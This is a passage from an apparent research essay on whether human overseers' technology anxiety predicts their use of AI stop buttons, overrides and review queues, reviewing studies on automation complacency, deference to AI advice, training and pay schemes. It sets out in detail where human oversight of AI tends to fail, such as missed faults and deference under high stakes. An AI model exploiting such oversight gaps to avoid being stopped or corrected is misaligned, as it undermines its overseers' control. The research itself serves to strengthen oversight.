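The better tool raises the average share of faults stopped from 40 per cent to more than 98 per cent, a bigger change than the gap between the two people under either design, and it nearly closes that gap. An overseer who distrusts the AI and expects it to do twice as much harm as it really would stops 80 per cent of faults with the hard-to-use tool. That is 20 points more than the calm overseer, but this difference also almost disappears with the pause. These numbers are invented, and with such a low threshold everyone would also pause sound systems far too often. The example shows that a hard-to-use tool can deter anxious people most, so an anxiety score would be most informative where the employer has the best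 reason to replace the tool.

A poorly designed tool can also create anxiety. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, an electrical fault filled a carriage with smoke and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked as intended, but nobody told them so, and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people climbed out onto the track. Investigators found that fear had spread because passengers "perceived little or no response" and could see no staff. An overseer who presses a button and gets no confirmation may feel similar anxiety, which a questionnaire about lasting anxiety would not have predicted.

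At the other extreme, where the rules forbid an override, as they did for some nurses in the National Nurses United survey, calm and anxious overseers will have the same record. Anxiety can affect behaviour most when overseers are allowed to intervene but doing so is burdensome, awkward or open to other people's judgement.

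## Whether anxiety scores predict what people do

A direct test would compare overseers' anxiety scores with a log of their stops, overrides, reviews and dashboard visits. Three searches of the research databases arXiv and PubMed found no such study of computer, technology or AI anxiety. One may exist in an engineering journal that those databases don't cover, or in a company's files. The closest studies either measured fear of technology or recorded how people dealt with a fallible machine, but none did both.

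### Two near misses

In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed 66 students and alumni of a Belgian maritime academy. About half were captains or officers of the watch, who are in charge of a ship's bridge. Participants first completed the 11-item Abbreviated Technology Anxiety Scale. They then looked at images of ships on potential collision courses, with advice from a simulated AI assistant, and rated several statements about the assistant, including "If my own view differed, I would override the assistant."

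The researchers had an anxiety score and an answer about overriding from each respondent, but they do not report whether the two were related. Instead, they compared anxiety across age groups and levels of sea experience, and found no significant differences. A correlation would have been weak evidence anyway, because respondents were predicting their own behaviour and the assistant's advice was always correct, so they had no fault to catch.

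The typical answer among professionals was 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most respondents disagreed with the anxious statements. Scores were higher or more varied on three statements: that technology complicates simple tasks, that keeping up with it is impossible, and that the respondent is often annoyed when using it. If irritation accounts for much of the difference between professionals' scores, a high score might be better at predicting who mutes alerts than who leaves a stop button unused.

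Other researchers recorded whether operators intervened but apparently did not measure their anxiety. *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024) describes pilot tests in which operators listened to an AI system talking with a person and were told to take over when the person seemed bored or the conversation broke down. Nearly half never took over, even when long silences made the breakdown obvious. The researchers blamed this partly on the operators' unfamiliarity with the system, and later added a message that appeared when a takeover was needed. A short questionnaire on technology anxiety before the tests could have shown whether the operators who never took over were also the most anxious.

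### Why intentions are weak evidence

Much of the research on what anxious people will do relies on asking them what they intend to do. Powell's review covers two outcomes of computer anxiety, performance and intention to use a computer. About half of the 35 articles on performance found no relation with anxiety, as did about 40 per cent of the 23 articles on intention. More than 90 per cent of the intention studies were single surveys.

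These counts are compatible with a small real effect. A third of the studies in the review had fewer than 125 participants. A study of 125 people would produce a statistically significant result about 60 per cent of the time if the true correlation were 0.20, and about 40 per cent of the time if it were 0.15. With an effect that small, we should expect mixed results. On the other hand, journals tend to prefer positive findings, so some null results were probably never published.

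A more basic problem with the intention studies is that they measure whether people intend to use the technology, not whether they would intervene in it. Someone who wants little to do with an AI system might avoid its controls, or might reject its output at every opportunity. A negative correlation between anxiety and intended use therefore fits the avoidance argument and the distrust argument equally well. Asking people whether they would press a stop button would be more relevant, but most of them would be guessing, because it is hard while filling in a form to imagine having ten seconds to decide, with an alarm sounding and a supervisor watching.

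Intentions and behaviour can also differ within one study. In a 1990 experiment by Harrington, McElroy and Morrow, which Powell summarises, 74 undergraduates received computer training. The more anxious students had less intention of using computers in future, but they also asked more questions. Their questions suggest that they were trying to learn, or were at least willing to ask for help, even though their intentions suggest withdrawal.

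Zhang and An (2026), in *Predictors of High School Students’ Intentions and Behaviors in Using AI Learning*, surveyed 513 pupils at three schools in Hangzhou, China, that already used AI learning tools. AI anxiety did not predict whether pupils intended to use the tools, but more anxious pupils reported seeking less help from AI, evaluating its answers less and applying its output less. With the other predictors held equal, a pupil one standard deviation above average in anxiety would score about an eighth of a standard deviation below average on evaluating answers (standardised effect −0.131).

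Evaluating meant comparing and verifying the AI's answers, which is close to what an overseer does with a review queue. If the distrust argument were right, anxious people would do more of it, so this result is evidence against that argument, though not strong evidence. Pupils who seldom ask an AI anything have few answers to check, whereas a reviewer is sent items to check without asking for them. The pupils also reported their own behaviour, and nervous pupils may be more modest about how carefully they check.

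### Fear of robots and computers in observed behaviour

Nomura, Kanda and colleagues (2008), in *Prediction of Human Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Using Psychological Scales for Anxiety*, observed how people behaved in simple encounters with a humanoid robot. The encounters included greeting the robot, telling it something about themselves and touching it. The researchers measured participants' anxiety about robots and negative attitudes towards them, using two scales they had developed. They found a relationship between these feelings and avoidance of communication with the robot, with signs of a difference between men and women.

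Of these studies, this one provides the best evidence that fear of a technology can predict observed behaviour towards it. The scales probably predicted behaviour better because their items were about robots and the participants then met one. The CARS items are about computers in general, so CARS may be worse at predicting how someone treats a particular AI tool.

This situation differs considerably from oversight, however. The participants were there to interact with the robot, not to supervise it, and avoiding conversation has no exact equivalent among the intervention tools. An overseer who dislikes being near a factory robot might be slow to approach its control panel, or might press stop as soon as the robot came close. Both are ways of avoiding the robot, but the first is under-use of the stop button and the second is probably over-use.

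*Web-Based Cognitive Testing of Older Adults in Person Versus at Home* (Cyr, Romero and Galin-Corini, 2021) compared CARS scores with observed performance in 32 healthy people over 65. They took the same kinds of computerised tests twice, once alone at home and once in a laboratory with an experimenter present. Half started at home. One test had 16 reasoning problems, split into two timed blocks of seven and a half minutes. CARS scores correlated with reasoning scores at −0.45 at home, but not significantly in the laboratory.

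The more anxious participants almost certainly reasoned worse at home, although a note under one of the paper's tables implies the opposite by listing higher CARS scores as meaning less anxiety. CARS scores correlated at −0.65 with an index on which higher scores mean more familiarity with computers and more positive attitudes to them. If higher CARS scores did mean less anxiety, the average of 40.3 would indicate severe anxiety, which is unlikely among volunteers who completed online tests by themselves. The note appears to swap CARS with a second anxiety questionnaire, whose scores correlated positively with both familiarity and reasoning.

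The avoidance argument gives a large role to embarrassment, which should make anxious people do worse when someone is watching. Here, however, the link appeared when they were alone. If that result is real, perhaps the experimenter's presence was reassuring because someone could help if the computer malfunctioned. An anxious overseer might then manage better in a staffed control room than alone at home.

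This is weak evidence, however. With 32 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the home correlation runs from about −0.69 to −0.12, and a laboratory correlation as strong as −0.3 would have counted as non-significant, so the two settings may not differ. Cyr and colleagues also compared three questionnaires with three kinds of test in two places, giving at least 18 correlations, about one of which would be significant by chance. They concluded that there was no consistent link between attitudes to computers and performance. A low score on a reasoning test is also not the same as a failure to intervene, although an overseer who reasons less well under pressure may miss more faults.

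### Questionnaires built to predict poor monitoring

Researchers who study aviation and other automated work have developed questionnaires about complacency, which is much closer to the problem of oversight than technology anxiety is. They define complacency as monitoring automation too little because it usually works. The Complacency Potential Rating Scale asks people to rate 20 statements about automation from 1 to 5. MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, quotes one about saving time by using a cash machine instead of a bank teller. An analysis of 139 undergraduates' answers found factors that included confidence, reliance and trust.

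A complacency scale measures something like trust in automation. If fear of technology makes people distrust automation, anxious overseers should score low on the scale, watch the system more closely and catch more faults.

MITRE describes a 2001 experiment by Prinzel, DeVries and colleagues that compared this scale and two other traits with performance on an automated task. DeVries's 2001 master's thesis, *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*, examined complacency potential together with proneness to boredom and cognitive failure, meaning everyday lapses of attention or memory. DeVries concluded that personality influences who becomes complacent. This suggests that questionnaires may help predict monitoring. But these questionnaires concern reliance, boredom and lapses of attention, so their success would not show that a fear questionnaire also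 predicts monitoring.

A later experiment included neuroticism, a trait closer to anxiety. *The impact of personality traits on automation complacency in human-machine collaborative systems* (Yuan and Han, 2025) tested 48 people on a computer simulation that required them to do several tasks at once. People who were less conscientious, less agreeable and more open to experience were more likely to be complacent. Neuroticism made no significant difference. With 48 people, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

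The question matters to the US Air Force because it wants to select people for jobs with automated systems. Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, combined correlations from earlier studies in work for the Air Force's research laboratory. Cognitive skills such as working memory, the ability to hold and use information in mind, were important for performance. The results for personality varied and seemed to depend on the circumstances. The researchers recommended studying whether tests of monitoring and multitasking could help with selection. Such tests would have applicants for oversight jobs do a sample of the work instead of describing their feelings about it.

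### People who pass decisions on

Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment with logged behaviour, reported in *Passing the Buck to AI*. They asked 810 online volunteers to judge whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. For each statement, participants could answer immediately or first see ChatGPT's verdict, and could then open its explanation. The verdict was wrong for four of the ten statements. Participants also completed a questionnaire on how they make decisions, which measured vigilance (searching carefully for information), buckpassing (leaving decisions to others) and hypervigilance (deciding in a hurried, anxious way).

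High buckpassers looked at the AI's verdict for 33 per cent of statements, and low buckpassers for 25 per cent. People who opened an explanation took an average of 14 seconds to answer, and 0.4 seconds less for each additional point on the 12-point buckpassing scale. More vigilant people took longer. Opening an explanation is similar to opening the evidence behind an item in a review queue, so the buckpassers resemble reviewers who approve items after a quick glance.

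Hypervigilance, the measure closest to anxiety, had no significant effect on any of the three outcomes: looking at the verdict, time spent on explanations and how much people said they had relied on the AI. This counts against a strong version of either anxiety argument. But hypervigilance and buckpassing correlated at 0.59, and the analysis estimated the effect of each with the other held constant. The null result therefore compares anxious deciders with calmer people who pass the buck just as much. Many anxious deciders also pass the buck, so hypervigilance on its own might have correlated with looking at the AI's verdict more often.

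Together, the three decision-making scores accounted for only 0.6 per cent of the variation in whether people looked at the verdict. Adding lasting differences between participants and between statements to the model raised this to 47 per cent. Participants probably did have consistent habits, but the scores reflected very little of them. The gap between people who rated their knowledge of nutrition as average and those who rated it above average was about four times as large as the effect of one standard deviation in buckpassing.

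When the AI's verdict was wrong, participants who looked at it answered correctly 23 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for those who did not look. The people who looked may have been less sure to begin with, so the verdict didn't necessarily cause the whole difference. But across all the statements, decision-making style made no significant difference to performance, with high buckpassers answering 68 per cent correctly and low buckpassers 71 per cent.

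Unlike overseers, the volunteers could ignore the AI entirely, and their wrong answers about food hurt nobody. Mei and colleagues suspect that harder tasks would strengthen the effect, because stress encourages people to hand decisions over. An overseer's formal responsibility might weaken it, since there may be nobody else to take the blame.

### Braking when the automation fails

A driving experiment comes closer to the use of a stop button. Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, put 30 young men, aged 20 on average, in a simulator and recorded when they braked to avoid obstacles. In five of the 20 trials in each automated condition, the automation failed and the driver needed to brake. Braking was unnecessary in the other 15, which included false warnings, so the researchers could count both under-use and over-use of the brake.

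Before driving, the men rated their trust in the automation and completed a personality questionnaire. The researchers calculated how each man's behaviour differed between semi-automated driving, which he had to monitor, and fully automated driving. Neither initial trust nor neuroticism reliably predicted the change in how long he looked at the instruments, how well he told hazards from non-hazards, or how quickly he braked. The correlations for neuroticism were between −0.19 and 0.29.

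These null results are less informative than they look. With 30 people, only a correlation above about 0.36 would be significant. The scores also measure changes between two conditions, so a nervous participant who braked too often in both could have shown no change. Five failures per condition give only a rough estimate of how well each person detects failures.

The two conditions differed more in the spread of the results than in the average. The men braked an average of 8.7 times out of 20 in fully automated driving and 7.9 times in semi-automated driving, but the standard deviation fell from 5.1 to 2.1. In semi-automated driving, the men had instructions to monitor the system and keep their hands on the wheel, and they lost points for braking needlessly. Clear duties and penalties may have made them behave more alike, as one would expect from the argument for job design, and that would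 leave less variation for any personality score to explain. However, the semi-automated condition always came last and used a different display, so practice or the screen could also have reduced the variation.

### Personality and changes of mind

Two other experiments recorded whether people changed a decision after seeing an AI's advice. A nurse overseeing an AI system would face a similar choice when deciding whether to follow an alert after first assessing the patient.

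Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025), in *Explain it Like I’m Me*, recruited 149 Americans who had passed a short test on machine learning. Participants predicted from census data whether each of eight people earned more than $50,000 a year, first alone and then with a model's prediction and a chart explaining it. The researchers chose difficult cases, and the model was right on four of the eight. Participants changed 34 per cent of their answers. In the main analysis, none of five personality traits, including neuroticism, predicted how often participants changed an answer or relied on the model inappropriately.

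The measure of inappropriate reliance could have hidden an effect because it added together two kinds of error, abandoning a correct answer to agree with the model and keeping a wrong answer when the model was right. If neurotic people made the first error less often and the second more often, the two differences would cancel out.

Khadar and colleagues then used statistical models that allowed for curved relationships and combinations of traits. Neuroticism combined with experience of machine learning predicted how people's trust changed, but no personality trait predicted what they did with the advice. Participants who scored better on the knowledge test less often relied inappropriately on the AI. The researchers tried many statistical models, so any one of these results could be a coincidence. They had set out to check an earlier experiment by Nimmo and colleagues, in which people classified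 hate speech with an AI's help for 20 minutes. Nimmo and colleagues also found no effect of personality, and warned of a "rabbit hole of personalization".

*Mindfulness, creative self-efficacy, and communal-agentic orientation in human–AI decision-making* (Francis Xavier, Hughes and Korunka, 2026) studied 549 professionals in the United Kingdom. Each made a budget decision, received input from an AI and could then revise the decision. Only 28.4 per cent did. Neither mindfulness nor creative self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to find creative solutions) had a significant effect on its own. The null result for self-efficacy is relevant because anxious people tend to have less confidence in their computer skills, although confidence in one's creativity is different.

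The two traits did interact. More mindful people seemed more likely to revise if their creative confidence was low and less likely if it was high, but the effect of mindfulness wasn't significant in either group. The researchers counted any revision, whether it moved towards the AI's recommendation or away from it. The experiment therefore measured willingness to reconsider, which an overseer needs, but not the ability to recognise bad advice.

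People's feelings about a particular AI system may predict their behavior better than their general traits do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust in the system they used and their tendency to follow its advice. However, it also reports negative correlations, from −0.17 to −0.35, within three groups that saw different explanations or none. One set of signs may be wrong. If both are right, the positive correlation must come from differences between the groups, which would mean that the explanations people saw mattered more than their individual trust.

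### Which way the evidence leans

No study measured fear of technology, recorded behaviour and scored how people responded to a machine's errors.

| Study | Measured fear of technology | Recorded behaviour | Scored responses to machine errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jirak and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Zhang and An | Yes | No | No |
| Nomura and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyr and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
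| Francis Xavier and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Mei and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Khadar and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |

The gap in the table makes the evidence one-sided. In the studies that measured fear of technology and found a link, anxious people communicated less, checked less or scored lower on a test. Brosnan (1999) likewise found that anxious students used a word processor less. None of these studies found that anxious people intervened more, but none gave participants a faulty machine to stop, so they could not have shown over-use of an intervention tool.

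With that reservation, the evidence leans slightly towards under-use and suggests that the problem may start before the decision to intervene. Anxious pupils reported evaluating AI answers less, and buckpassers spent less time on explanations. Examining less evidence would lower an overseer's sensitivity. The avoidance argument instead mainly predicts a high criterion, which nobody has measured in anxious overseers.

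The distrust argument still has some support. The driving simulator study at Ulm linked anxiety to lower trust, and trust in a system may affect whether people follow its advice. But those results come from different people and different tasks, and nobody has tested whether people with higher anxiety scores override a system needlessly because they distrust it.

These experiments most strongly support the argument that the job matters more than the person, because general traits predicted so little even in large samples. But null results for neuroticism and mindfulness do not rule out an effect of fear of technology, since a person can worry about health, money and other people and still be relaxed with a computer. The scales that did predict behaviour towards a robot were about robots, so a questionnaire about fear of pressing stop or rejecting an AI's output might do better than any of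 the traits tested here.

Employers currently have some reason to expect that people with high anxiety scores will check slightly less in a review queue, but no good evidence on whether they will use the stop button more or less.

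## Whether the effect survives training and pay

Most people in the studies so far had little training on the system they used and little to lose by handling it badly. Overseers will probably have more training and more to lose. Training might make them less anxious or reduce the effect of anxiety on what they do, and pay might give them a reason to act despite it.

### What training does to anxiety

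Powell found 41 articles on computer training and anxiety. Most reported that training reduced anxiety, and just over 10 per cent found no relation. More than half of the studies measured anxiety before and after training, which makes them better evidence of cause than the one-time surveys that dominate the rest of the field. These studies still need comparison groups, because people who score very high once tend to score closer to the average the next time, even without training.

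There are exceptions. Brown and Coney followed 51 medical interns for three months and found no change in their anxiety. Carlson and Wright found that students became more anxious after a basic computer course. Of these groups, the interns are probably the most like overseers, since they were learning to use computers while doing a demanding job.

The way a trainer presents the material also matters. Martocchio gave 76 university employees a three-hour course. Anxiety fell among those told that computer skill is acquired, but not among those told that it is a fixed ability. Webster, Heian and Michelman (1990), in *Computer Training and Computer Anxiety in the Educational Process*, found better results when they labelled training "play" rather than "work". The training method was more strongly related to the results than the trainees' computer anxiety was.

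Some training methods suit anxious people poorly. Harrington, McElroy and Morrow, whose anxious students asked more questions, compared lectures with computer-based training. According to Powell, the computer-based training did not reduce anxiety and worked less well for anxious students. Those who didn't get the method they preferred made more errors. Among students who did get it, anxious and calm people no longer differed in whether they intended to use computers. Intentions are weak evidence, but an online module about a stop button may not work well for anxious people, who most need the training.

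In Szajna's study of 162 undergraduates, anxiety was associated with performance early in an introductory computer course, but not at all in an intermediate one. Practice may have made anxiety irrelevant, or the students whom anxiety hindered most may never have enrolled in the second course. Szajna also reported low reliability for an anxiety measure, which would make any link harder to detect.

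### Treating the fear itself

Rosen, Sears and Weil (1993), in *Treating technophobia*, evaluated a five-week programme for reducing computerphobia among 162 students taking a course that required computers. Some students were treated individually and others in a group. Powell notes that the treatment involved no computers, so it addressed their fear rather than their skill.

The students' anxiety fell and their knowledge grew, both by more than among comparable students in ten-week courses that used computers. They also earned better grades in their computer course and dropped out of it less often, although the abstract gives two incompatible figures for the fall in dropouts, 50 per cent and eightfold. The gains held six months later among the 41 students whom the researchers examined again, who were also using computers much more.

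Those 41 were only a quarter of the original group, and they may have been the ones who benefited most. People who dropped out of the programme were more anxious than both those who stayed and students who never started it. A voluntary programme for anxious overseers might likewise lose the most anxious ones.

### Less anxiety, or less influence

A training course can lower everyone's anxiety without weakening the link between anxiety and behaviour. Suppose overseers take 5 seconds to stop a failing system, plus 0.2 seconds for each point on an anxiety scale. An overseer who scores 60 takes 17 seconds, and one who scores 30 takes 11. The table compares three kinds of training, with invented effects.

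| Training | Anxious overseer | Calm overseer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 s | 11 s | 6 s |
| Reassurance that lowers both scores by 10 points | 15 s | 9 s | 6 s |
| Treatment that lowers only the anxious person's score, by 20 points | 13 s | 11 s | 2 s |
| Drill that cuts the delay to 0.05 s per point | 8 s | 6.5 s | 1.5 s |

Reassurance makes both people faster, but the anxiety score predicts who is slower just as well as before. The drill removes most of the difference in speed but leaves both as anxious as they were. Training studies usually find a fall in average anxiety, but an employer can learn little from that about whether the scores will still predict behaviour after training.

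A study of police training offers some evidence that practice can have the effect the drill has here. Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011), in *Training with anxiety*, had 27 officers shoot at an opponent who in some trials fired back with coloured soap cartridges. At first the officers were less accurate when the opponent fired back. One group then practised under those conditions while a control group practised without the anxiety. Afterwards, the first group's accuracy no longer fell when the opponent fired back.

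An earlier trial by Oudejans had a similar result with 17 officers. *Facing the fear*, a review of pressure training for musicians, says that the cartridges hurt and that the training took only three one-hour sessions. The control group practised on cardboard targets and remained as impaired under pressure as before. A calm demonstration of the stop button may therefore not prepare overseers for an alarm.

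The anxiety in both trials came from the situation, so the trials show that people can learn to perform under pressure, but not that training closes the gap between people who are anxious by temperament and people who aren't. The officers were also practising a physical skill, whereas the hard part for an overseer is deciding whether to press a button.

When the task is a decision, anxiety can push people towards acting. In *Shoot or don't shoot?*, 36 officers watched suspects on video and had to decide quickly whether to fire. When a cannon that could fire small plastic bullets at the officers was switched on, they shot more often at suspects who were surrendering. In signal detection terms, their criterion for shooting fell. They could deal with the threat by shooting. An overseer who fears what the AI is about to do is in a similar position, because stopping the system ends the danger,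 but one who fears colleagues' opinions can avoid that threat by waiting.

A drill that only rehearses stopping the system might therefore reduce hesitation by teaching people to stop it too readily. Trainers can guard against this by including alarms for which the right response is to leave the system running, and by recording both unnecessary stops and missed ones.

### Practising on real failures

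Automation researchers have tested whether people monitor a machine better after they have seen it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers told everyone that the aid could fail. It worked perfectly throughout training for one group but missed two faults out of ten for the other.

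In the test session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80 per cent overlooked that fault, compared with 18.2 per cent of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault three faults later, 22.2 per cent of the first group and 18.2 per cent of the second overlooked it. The first group had apparently learned as much from one unannounced failure as the second had from training.

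The lesson did not carry over to other kinds of failure. At the end of the session the aid raised an alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. The students who had experienced misses watched more closely when the aid was silent, but were no more careful about checking what it told them. The percentages are rough because the analysis included only 23 students, but an 80 per cent failure rate among people who had been warned is hard to dismiss.

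Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, then tested how 88 students responded to wrong diagnoses from the aid. All the students had been warned that the aid was imperfect and told to check it. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 20.4 per cent of those seeing their first one followed it, compared with 4.5 per cent of those who had already seen one.

Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked all the relevant readings. The other five had, but four of them could not properly report what the readings showed. We would expect someone preoccupied with their own worries to look at readings without taking them in, but neither experiment measured anxiety, so we don't know how anxious those four were.

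*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a well-known review, gives a less hopeful account of training. It concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that experts have both problems. The two spacecraft experiments mostly fit this account. Warnings did little in either, and nearly a fifth of the students who had experienced misses still overlooked a fault. But experiencing failures firsthand did reduce errors of the same kind, by enough to matter to an employer.

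This training could also change what an anxiety score predicts. Before training, anxious overseers might be better than calm ones at noticing silent failures, because calm overseers trust the system and stop looking. If a few planted failures make everyone look, that advantage should shrink. Anxious overseers' disadvantage in acting should also shrink if the training includes practice using the stop or override, not only noticing faults.

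### What coding-agent users do with experience

Records from Claude Code show how people's use of intervention tools changes over hundreds of sessions, outside any training course. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* links the higher rate to roughly 750 sessions of use.

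Experienced users also interrupt the agent more. People with about ten sessions behind them interrupt 5 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users interrupt about 9 per cent. Anthropic's explanation is that people start by approving each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, and later let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong.

If so, turning off approval prompts can reflect confidence in a different tool. An employer who counted only disabled prompts would mistake many attentive users for negligent ones. Experience has not made people approve everything either. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to carry out single actions.

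Anthropic did not measure anxiety, so we don't know whether anxious users make this change more slowly or interrupt more once they have made it. The figures also come from different people at each level of experience, so someone who found the agent alarming may have stopped using it after a week and be missing from the experienced group. The interruption rates don't show how many interruptions were necessary, and users have more to interrupt when agents run for longer without approval.

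Giving up also changes with expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to rate how well each user understood the task. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without producing any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. This resembles the withdrawal that an anxiety scale is supposed to predict, but most of the difference disappears among people with only modest knowledge of the subject. An employer who saw it in new overseers should probably teach them more about the task before asking about their anxiety.

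### What different kinds of pay should do

Most employers pay overseers a wage. They could also offer a bonus for accuracy, charge a penalty for needless stops or hold people liable for missed faults. To see how each should affect an anxious overseer, let F be what the overseer personally loses by stopping a sound system, L what they lose by missing a fault, and a the unpleasantness of pressing the button, expressed in money. If p is their estimate of the chance of a fault, stopping costs them a + (1 − p)F on average, and waiting costs them pL. They should stop when

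p > (F + a)/(F + L)

For a calm overseer, a is zero, so fear raises the threshold by a/(F + L). Suppose that a is £20. If the overseer loses an accuracy bonus after either kind of error, F and L are equal.

| Scheme | F | L | Calm overseer stops above | Anxious overseer stops above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy bonus of £50 | £50 | £50 | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy bonus of £100 | £100 | £100 | 50% | 60% |
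| £50 bonus and a £100 penalty for needless stops | £150 | £50 | 75% | 85% |
| £50 bonus and £100 liability for missed faults | £50 | £150 | 25% | 35% |

Doubling the bonus halves the gap between the two people without changing how readily the calm one stops. The penalty and the liability also halve the gap, because the total at stake is the same £200. But the penalty makes both people slower to stop, which is dangerous for someone who already hesitates, while the liability makes both quicker.

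The formula doesn't include a wage, since the overseer receives it whatever they decide. A wage matters at the moment of decision only if a mistake could get them fired, and then it works like a penalty or a liability, depending on which mistakes lead to dismissal. Anthropic's testers were paid and knew they were being evaluated on something, and most still approved the dangerous command.

Money should do less for overseers whose anxiety takes the form of distrust, because they overestimate p, the chance of a fault. Under the liability scheme, a calm person who always overestimated it by 20 percentage points would stop the system when the real chance was only 5 per cent. A penalty for needless stops would offset this bias, but removing it would require a better understanding of the system.

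The formula also assumes that a, the value of fear in pounds, stays the same when the stakes change. If raising the total at stake from £100 to £200 also makes pressing the button twice as unpleasant, a rises from £20 to £40 and the gap stays at 20 points. Higher stakes could also leave an anxious person with less attention for the evidence, and paying for accuracy cannot restore that attention.

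### When more is at stake

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested what happens when people have more to lose. Online participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of virtual creatures. They judged 40 images alone, then judged them again with advice from an AI that diagnosed 28 of the 40 correctly. After exclusions, the analysis included 52 people.

In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild, and participants expected a £1.50 bonus that would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75 per cent. In the raised-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive. These participants expected £4.50, but would start to lose it below 90 per cent. Everyone received £4.50 in the end.

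People with more at stake took longer over each decision when they had the AI's advice, but they were no more accurate. They accepted more of its wrong answers, a small to medium effect (r = 0.27). When the AI contradicted a correct answer they had given on their own, the typical participant in the high-stakes group kept that answer 33 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent in the low-stakes group, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

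Johnson also examined whether extra time helped people hold on to a correct answer. In the low-stakes group, one standard deviation more time roughly tripled the odds that they did (an odds ratio of 3.09). In the raised-stakes group, the odds ratio was 0.99 (3.09 × 0.32). Johnson describes people under raised stakes as increasingly deferring to the AI the longer they deliberated, but a ratio so close to 1 suggests only that the extra time stopped helping.

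For an overseer, this is a failure to override. The participants weren't selected for anxiety, yet higher stakes made them behave somewhat as anxious people would under the avoidance argument. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may hand responsibility to the AI when they can't verify their own judgement. Anxious people might do this more, and a large bonus would then widen the gap that it should narrow according to the formula. Johnson did not measure anxiety, so the experiment can't show whether they do.

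The study also can't isolate the effect of money, because the two groups differed in the bonus, the accuracy they needed and the seriousness of the disease. The 90 per cent target was far above the AI's 70 per cent accuracy, so participants may have thought they were bound to fail. Both groups gave the task the same median importance, 5 out of 5, so the stakes may not have felt very different.

Being on call also raises the stakes, because a person who might have to answer an alarm can't fully relax. Sprajcer, Jay and colleagues (2020), in *Are Individuals with Low Trait Anxiety Better Suited to On-Call Work?*, combined three laboratory studies of 70 healthy men aged 20 to 35. Each man spent one control night in the laboratory, knowing nobody would call him, and two nights on call. The next day he took a ten-minute reaction test four times, and a response slower than half a second counted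 as a lapse.

In one of the studies, 24 men were told before bed that their alarm would be either loud, and that nobody had ever missed it, or quiet enough to miss. After the control night, men with higher trait anxiety had more lapses, about 1.7 extra per test for every 10 points on the anxiety scale. After the night with the loud alarm, the link was significantly weaker, at 0.6 extra lapses per 10 points. Perhaps having something to be ready for helped anxious men concentrate.

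But one unusual participant seems to have produced this pattern. When the researchers left him out, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The figures also look odd, since the link was even weaker after the quiet-alarm night (−0.2 lapses per 10 points), but that change was not significant. The other two studies found no relation between trait anxiety and lapses. Sprajcer and colleagues concluded that higher trait anxiety did not harm on-call performance.

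One of those two studies is relevant to the fear of being judged. On one on-call night, the men knew they would have to give a five-minute speech in front of a researcher when they woke. Compared with the control night, nervousness before bed increased more in anxious men than in calm men. The same difference was not quite significant on the night before a silent reading task. This agrees with the earlier evidence that computer-anxious people fear embarrassment, but part of the difference arose because men with higher trait anxiety were, if anything, slightly less nervous on the control night.

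The on-call studies are a poor test for people with high anxiety, because the researchers excluded anyone with severe symptoms. The men's trait anxiety scores averaged about 31 on a scale from 20 to 80. The studies also measured general anxiety rather than anxiety about technology, and the men had no AI system to oversee.

### Who takes the job, and who stays

The most anxious people may rarely work in oversight jobs, because they can decline the work or leave it. Police officers are an example. Participants in a study of officers' shooting decisions had significantly lower trait anxiety than the general population, according to *The Anxiety Bias*, a summary of the study by Tactical Science. The reported test statistic, t(28) = 5.22, implies a sample of 29 and a gap of about 5.22/√29, or 0.97 of the officers' standard deviation. That is a large difference, though the volunteers for a shooting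 study may have been calmer than their colleagues.

In a 1990 study of about 360 students, Kernan and Howard found that computer anxiety did not predict who withdrew from the course. Anxious students may have stayed because they needed the credit, and anxious overseers may likewise stay in their jobs because they need the salary.

Higher pay might persuade anxious people to accept or keep an oversight job they would otherwise avoid. An anxiety score might then predict behaviour better than it would in a badly paid team with few anxious people, where scores vary less and any correlation with behaviour shrinks. The anxious people who do stay in such a team may also be unusual, perhaps because they are conscientious or have found ways to cope.

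Some people become overseers without choosing to, however. A nurse who took a hospital job years ago becomes one when the hospital installs a sepsis alert, so self-selection does little to screen out anxious people there. Henderson, Deane and Ward surveyed 103 health care professionals in 1995 and found that nurses had more computer anxiety than administrators, even though the nurses were better educated. If anxiety scores predict anything about overseers, they are more likely to do so in hospitals and schools that assign oversight to existing staff than among specialists who applied to monitor AI systems.

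### What should fade and what could last

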